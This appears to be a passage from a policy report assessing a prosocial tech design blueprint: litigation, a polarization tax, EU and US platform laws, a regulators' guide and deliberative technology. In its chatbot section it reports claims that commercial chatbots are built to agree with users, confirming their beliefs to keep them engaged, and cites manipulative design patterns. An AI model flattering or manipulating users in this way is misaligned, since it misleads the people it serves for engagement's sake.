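The court treated design as a possible cause of injury in its own right, which supports one part of the Blueprint. But this reasoning doesn't extend to polarization. Autoplay can keep a child awake whatever is playing, whereas Build Up had to read what people had written to measure polarization.

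Most later cases have settled. Meta and Snap both settled with two teenagers in what would have been the second Los Angeles trial, and Snap's deals ended it during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A verdict in the district's case would have been more relevant to Schirch's proposal, because harm to a public body is closer to harm to society than harm to an individual is.

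The states' cases against Meta come closest. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million, which Meta said it would appeal. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Through the settlements, governments received money for harm to many people. But the suits concerned teenagers, not divided societies, and a settlement sets no legal precedent. The $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October is a separate matter, because that case was about deceiving users.

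### A tax on polarization

The tax proposal comes from Build Up. In *Societal Divides as a Taxable Negative Externality of Digital Platforms*, Puig (2023) argues that platforms produce division as a by-product of seeking profit, much as a factory produces smoke. Moderation and redesign both need the companies' cooperation, and a tax would give companies a reason to cooperate, which they largely lack when divisive posts hold people's attention. Puig considers basing the tax on a direct measure of polarization or on one of four proxies, and rejects two of the proxies.

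Schirch takes up a direct charge on platforms, based on their "polarization footprint". The revenue could pay for media literacy, civic technology or mental health programmes. She accepts that enforcement would depend on the new metrics, and this dependence is the proposal's weakest point. Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, a slur against a neighbouring tribe may do little harm in a quiet month and a great deal in the week before a disputed election. To set a fair rate, a government would need to know how much harm each unit of footprint does, and Build Up's study does not provide that.

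Companies would also have reason to improve the score without reducing the harm. Puig Larrauri and colleagues calculate how fragmented a platform is from the 100 accounts it recommends to the most people. A platform that recommended the same 100 accounts to everybody would get a perfect score on this part of the footprint, even if all 100 belonged to state broadcasters.

The measurements are good enough for less demanding uses than taxation. For example, Banim (2025), in *Very Large Online Platforms*, proposes using the footprint to inform European citizens about the platforms they use. A mistake in a published table embarrasses a company but can be corrected in the next edition, so it is less serious than a mistake in a tax assessment, which may cost the company millions.

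### Could a government tax dissent?

Build Up's rules for annotators show how a polarization tax could punish protest. They class "all police officers are dogs" as definitely polarizing because it insults a group, but a protester might well write this after a police shooting. The rules leave some room for anger, since simply swearing at one person isn't classed as polarizing. But they also treat blaming a group for society's problems as polarizing, and protest movements often do this.

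This may be a sensible way to study hostility. But if a tax were based on it, a platform would owe more for spreading the protester's post, and its cheapest response might be to show fewer posts about the police.

Justice Everywhere's *'Polluter Pays'* defends a similar levy on the ground that it penalises companies for amplifying harmful content and leaves individuals free to speak. This is partly right, because the protester could still post. But protesters want an audience, and the levy would give the platform a reason to take it away.

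Schirch warns that autocratic governments could use design rules for political ends, and that definitions of "prosocial" may reflect dominant values and marginalise dissent. She does not apply these warnings to the tax, where they seem most urgent because the same government could define polarization and collect the money. Leaving criticism of the police and other state bodies out of the polarization score would help. Having an independent agency measure polarization would also help, except in countries where the government controls the agencies.

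In the United States, companies would fight such a tax as a restriction on speech. Meta's chief legal officer said New Mexico's privacy suit sought to "impose a tax on speech", as Schuettler reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). A charge that rose with the number of hostile posts would fit that description far better than the suit does.

Other proposed taxes avoid the problem because they do not depend on what people say. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose a flat 50 per cent tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, according to MIT Sloan. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) proposes taxing the capture of attention. An advertising tax needs no annotators and would be much harder to turn against protesters. However, two companies with the same digital advertising revenue would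 owe the same amount even if one had made its feed far less hostile.

### Competition and funding

Schirch wants competition authorities to guarantee smaller companies fair access to the technical connections they need, and to stop large ones from bundling their products. Authorities could also break up companies that dominate several layers of technology, such as hardware, cloud services and app stores. She warns that break-ups could weaken moderation, make safety standards inconsistent and create new security holes, so she says they should come with design standards and transparency rules.

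Breaking up these companies is also difficult. Schirch's list of cases includes the Federal Trade Commission's suit over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but a federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025. Even a successful break-up might not make feeds less hostile. If Instagram and Facebook were rivals, both would still sell advertising, and they might compete harder for users' attention.

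This is why funding matters to the plan. Schirch suggests grants, government contracts, prizes, user-owned cooperatives, and public guarantees that reduce risk for private investors. She also mentions quadratic funding, which matches donations and favours projects with many small donors over those with a few rich ones. Some public money could depend on results, which would again require metrics that work.

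Prosocial companies could cover their running costs by charging subscriptions or usage fees. Schirch gives Netflix, Microsoft and Salesforce as examples of companies that avoid invasive advertising or coercive tactics for keeping users engaged. Netflix is an odd example, because it plays the next episode automatically unless the viewer turns this off, and since 2022 it has sold a cheaper plan with advertisements.

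## Influence on platform regulation and AI design

In the year and a half since the Blueprint came out, most of the people who have used it were already close to the Council. Governments have moved in the direction Schirch recommends, but largely through laws that predate it. Her colleagues have extended the Blueprint's argument, first in a guide for regulators and then in work on chatbots.

### Documents that use the Blueprint

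*Advancing ‘prosocial tech design’ and shaping the EU's platform design governance* (Reviglio and Giovanardi, 2025) came out before the Blueprint. Written for the European University Institute, it reports on the Florence workshop on the Blueprint's draft and adds recommendations for policymakers. The institute's Global PeaceTech Hub co-organised the workshop, and Schirch credits Giovanardi as a contributor to the Blueprint, so the paper is a partner's development of the idea rather than adoption by an outsider.

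Project Liberty, an American technology-reform group, brought the certification scheme to a wider audience in its 2025 newsletter *What if we certified digital platforms based on their prosocial outcomes?* The newsletter compares certified platforms to cars that meet safety standards and restaurants that pass health inspections, but it doesn't name an auditor, a budget or a platform willing to apply. Project Liberty is loosely tied to the Council through More in Common, which belongs to Project Liberty's alliance and was in the Council's original working group.

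Other mentions are less substantial. IPS's *Rethinking Digital Platform Design* (2025), an opinion article from a news agency, praises the Blueprint and closely paraphrases its sentence about harms that stem from deliberate choices. The Living Library, an online digest, carried Schirch's summary. All of these mentions discuss or publicize the Blueprint, and none shows that a regulator or company changed a design because of it.

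### Slachmuijlder's guide for regulators

The most substantial extension is *Prosocial Tech Design Regulation: A Practical Guide*, which the Council released in November 2025. Lena Slachmuijlder, Schirch's co-chair, developed it. As Slachmuijlder (2025), in *How to Rethink Regulation with Prosocial Design*, explains, it offers regulators five interventions:

- turn off infinite scroll, autoplay and similar features by default, especially for children
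- make minors' accounts private, restrict messages from strangers, and assess how new features affect children before launch
- offer "better feed" modes that favour quality and diversity, with algorithms that auditors can inspect and users can adjust
- test major design changes and publish a log of them
- survey users regularly about abuse, polarization, well-being and whether their time was well spent.

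This is much narrower than the Blueprint, because the five don't include certification, the polarization tax, product liability, break-ups or public funding. The narrower scope seems sensible, since a media regulator in a small country can't break up Meta but may be able to require a privacy default.

The guide also differs from Schirch on measurement. Schirch prefers automatically collected data, whereas Slachmuijlder wants rolling surveys. Slachmuijlder is probably right, since surveys can show whether people felt threatened, which a count of replies can't. She also proposes an observatory for Africa in which academics, user groups, policymakers and companies would share the work of monitoring harm.

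Twenty contributors and reviewers from five regions worked on the guide, as did several Council members. Slachmuijlder held workshops in the Sahel and took an early draft to a UNESCO conference in Cabo Verde attended by 13 West African governments, and then to forums in Lagos and Bangkok. In nearly every consultation, people asked her why platforms seemed safer for children in some countries than in others. The Neely Center, where she is a fellow, reports that after publication she taught the guide to African and French-speaking media regulators in Dakar and presented it at an academic conference on platform governance. Regulators have therefore heard the proposals but may not adopt them.

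Emerging Evaluations Project's *Click by click* describes the Asia session of the Council's 2026 Expo, held in late May and hosted from Bishkek, where Niamh Hanafin of Ireland's media regulator spoke about enforcement. Her agency matters far beyond Ireland because 16 of the 26 largest platforms and search engines under EU supervision have their headquarters there. It has opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram explain their recommender systems properly and avoid manipulative interfaces. The cases rest on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lawmakers passed more than two years before Schirch published the Blueprint.

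### Laws that share the approach

The Digital Services Act is the closest thing to large-scale design governance. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. By July it had reached a similar preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook, and said that Meta should change their design. In *Making the Case for Actionable Prosocial Design Research*, Hingle and Kamin (2026) argue that this is half of what is needed, because platforms also need research on what to build instead.

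The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would extend consumer law to platform design. Its contents were still in dispute in May 2026, when Albert, Sax and Helberger, in *Digital Fairness Act*, urged the EU to ban manipulative and addictive design for users of all ages. They also want companies to have to prove that their designs don't exploit people, so that regulators don't have to prove that they do.

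Slachmuijlder writes that platforms made 128 design changes because of Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code. The figure comes from the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation on children’s digital lives*, which also covered Britain's Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act, so it does not isolate the code's effect. For that study, Wood (2024), a former regulator, recorded changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and 2024. Wood also asked 50 companies for evidence, and eight answered.

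Still, 42 of the 128 changes came in 2021, the year the code took full effect, so the code probably pushed companies to act. A separate count, Children and Screens' *UK’s Age-Appropriate Design Code Ushers in Nearly 100 Safe Digital Space Changes*, did not examine whether platforms kept to their announcements. It also notes that Beeban Kidron, who conceived the code, founded 5Rights, so 5Rights has an interest in the code's success. Even 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives phase II*, which covers 2024 to 2026, acknowledges significant questions about how effective the existing rules are.

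Minnesota has two relevant laws, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, is fighting both. One makes companies disclose how their algorithms work. NetChoice (2025) sued over it in June 2025, arguing that it interferes with how companies curate speech and exposes trade secrets. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, responded that companies had tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret", according to the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*.

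The other law requires pop-up health warnings that users must acknowledge before continuing. NetChoice sued over it in April 2026. The law was on hold by 1 July (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026), and in August the state was still urging a federal judge to dismiss the suit (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026).

None of these laws can be credited to the Blueprint. Slachmuijlder says that rules in Minnesota, Indonesia, Britain and the EU informed her guide, so the laws had at least some influence on the Council.

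### The free-speech objection

Like the Council, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, opposes manipulative interfaces. But EFF's *Digital Fairness in the EU* asks lawmakers to prohibit them "without resorting to design mandates". EFF fears rules that would make platforms control their users more closely, especially rules requiring them to check everyone's age. It would rather limit the collection of personal data and let people connect outside apps to the services they use, which is close to Schirch's fifth tier.

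A platform can't make minors' accounts private by default, as the guide recommends, unless it knows or guesses which users are minors. This is a difficulty for Slachmuijlder's claim that none of the guide's five interventions requires surveillance. Applying the protective setting to everyone would avoid the problem, and the guide already takes this approach to autoplay and infinite scroll.

Some American judges have objected to platform laws on free speech grounds. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that banned features that platforms know can have harmful effects. The judge found that it prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). A month earlier, another judge blocked Colorado's health warnings for minors because they probably violated the First Amendment, according to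 Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The Colorado ruling doesn't bind Minnesota courts, but it suggests that Minnesota's warnings could also be blocked. In February 2026 a court blocked Virginia's limits on children's access, according to Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*.

The companies don't always win. In June 2026 a Nebraska judge blocked age checks and parental consent but let stand a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The same month a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors, a ruling that Mike Masnick criticises on Techdirt. Most of the decisions against the states are preliminary, so the laws could still survive.

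Slachmuijlder and the speakers at the Expo reply, as Schirch does, that design rules need not judge content. This is a good answer to fears of government censorship, but it doesn't fully answer the American objection. Minnesota's warning label requires no judgment of any post, but NetChoice still objects because platforms would have to express "the government's preferred message", according to the complaint quoted by MPR News (2026).

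The Arkansas law did not single out posts, but it banned features based on their effects, so a company would have had to work out which ways of presenting speech were lawful. A rule that requires an off switch for one named feature, such as autoplay, is probably legally safer because it does not change how posts are ranked or make the company express a message.

### Chatbots built to agree

The Neely Center now has a second design code, which covers AI chatbots, companions, assistants and therapists. It is meant to preserve the information and efficiency that people want from these products while reducing social and emotional risks. For instance, a chatbot could still explain a tax form but not tell users that it missed them. The Center says the code informs discussions with companies and policymakers, as well as the work of state attorneys general who are suing technology companies. The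 Center also helped write the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies*, which advises courts on what to order when a social media or chatbot company loses a case.

Slachmuijlder made the Council's case about chatbots in *Designed to Agree*, a 2026 essay for the Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter. She argues that most commercial chatbots reinforce what users already believe because this keeps them coming back. Her main evidence is a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries. It found that social media was nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make people doubt their beliefs, and that 77 per cent of respondents wished AI did better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. She also cites a review by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which identified 37 manipulative patterns that could apply to chatbots, including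 one-sided framing that confirms a user's beliefs.

The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence doesn't establish it. People may doubt their beliefs less after using a chatbot because they mostly ask it about recipes and spreadsheets. A list of manipulative patterns doesn't show how many chatbots use them, or whether the companies chose them to retain users.

### What happened when chatbots argued back

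Slachmuijlder's hopeful evidence is stronger. For *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 1,035 American adults in January and February 2025. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, then wrote a few sentences defending their most extreme view. They then sent at least six messages to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they knew was an AI.

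Three versions of the bot argued against the participant. One was blunt. A receptive version, used only in the first experiment, hedged and acknowledged the participant's position. A listening version did the same and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters instead.

The blunt bot moderated people's views about as much as the listening bot did. Compared with the control group, the two bots reduced extremity by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The arguments seem to have caused the change, regardless of the bots' manner. But the groups' views did not differ significantly in the first experiment alone, so this result depends heavily on the second.

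The bot's manner did affect how participants felt about people who disagreed with them. On a cold-to-warm scale, the listening bot improved feelings by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the firefighter chat and by 0.55 compared with the blunt bot, so the blunt bot seems to have left people colder than if they had not discussed politics at all. The receptive bot that asked no questions did no better than the firefighter chat. People who talked to the listening bot were also more willing to talk to a human opponent than those who talked to the blunt bot.

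Hruschka and Appel took all their measurements immediately after the chat, used one model, and did not compare it with a human conversation. Participants spoke more receptively to a bot that was receptive to them, but were no more receptive when they replied to another person on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel warn that the technique could make people more open to racist or undemocratic views, and they deliberately chose issues on which moderation seemed desirable.

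A chatbot may not be needed to reduce polarization. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) reports another pair of experiments, in which an AI reduced polarization on Ukraine and immigration. The effect in the first experiment lasted a month. But in the second, paid human persuaders and a plain written text worked about as well as the AI.

Slachmuijlder reports that the listening bot made views less extreme, but leaves out that the blunt one did too. More importantly for her argument, no bot in Hruschka and Appel's experiments agreed with the participant about politics. The experiments support building chatbots that disagree politely, but they don't show whether agreeable chatbots polarize people.

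### Public input into AI rules

Schirch's work on AI has mostly been about how the public can help set the rules for it. She and her lab joined an OpenAI-funded project, led by Andrew Konya of Remesh, to develop a way for the public to give input on how assistants such as ChatGPT are governed. Remesh makes software in which people answer questions in their own words and react to one another's answers. The Kroc Institute at Notre Dame, which hosts her lab, says the team's December 2023 paper, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, describes the process developed under the first grant. OpenAI then chose the lab for a second round. Getting an AI company to act on the public's answers is a separate problem, and later peacebuilding trials of the same kind of software have also struggled to get answers acted on.

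Schirch has since concentrated on that wider use. *Deliberative Technology* (Schirch 2024) reports on a workshop for 45 peacebuilders. Toda Peace Institute's *Navigating New Tech for Public Deliberation in Polarized Contexts* describes a 2025 meeting of 30 experts and practitioners to work on a handbook. Schirch is also vice chair of the Scientific Panel on AI and Peacebuilding at the International Panel on the Information Environment, according to her IPIE profile. Toda Peace Institute's *Interoperable Deliberative Technology* records subsequent trials in Yemen, West Africa and Central Asia.

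The fullest account of such trials is again by Slachmuijlder, not Schirch. *Deliberative Technologies in Youth, Peace & Security* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) draws on 18 months of work with young people, mostly in Africa. In Nigeria, organisers reviewing a national plan let people send voice notes over WhatsApp. People reported police abuses, exclusion from education and ethnic tension, which had been less visible in meetings in the capital. In an online session with 51 young people from Africa and Europe, participants complained of "participation without power".

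Pol.is consultations can produce little data. For one on American policy towards violent extremism, covering 42 countries, organisers sent a link to 113 young people, who produced 61 statements and 857 votes. If all 113 took part, each voted on fewer than eight statements on average. Slachmuijlder reports strong agreement on several points, but that is too few votes to treat the results as the view of young people in 42 countries. An attempt in South Sudan failed for lack of internet access, so the team instead used a survey that worked offline and by text message.

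Slachmuijlder calls the main difficulty an "uptake gap". The software quickly showed where people agreed, but organisers often lacked the time or money to interpret the results and report back. Participants who never hear back can feel used. Coalition leaders sometimes learned that young people who were not present disagreed with the consensus the leaders had assumed. None of her four main cases ends with a government changing a policy in response.

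Anonymity let participants speak more freely about dangerous subjects, but it also made some organisers hesitate to cite the results in official meetings, because they couldn't show who had taken part. Slachmuijlder recommends attaching a short note to each set of results, explaining whom the organisers reached and how. This would help officials judge the results, but the 113 invited participants would still not be a representative sample.
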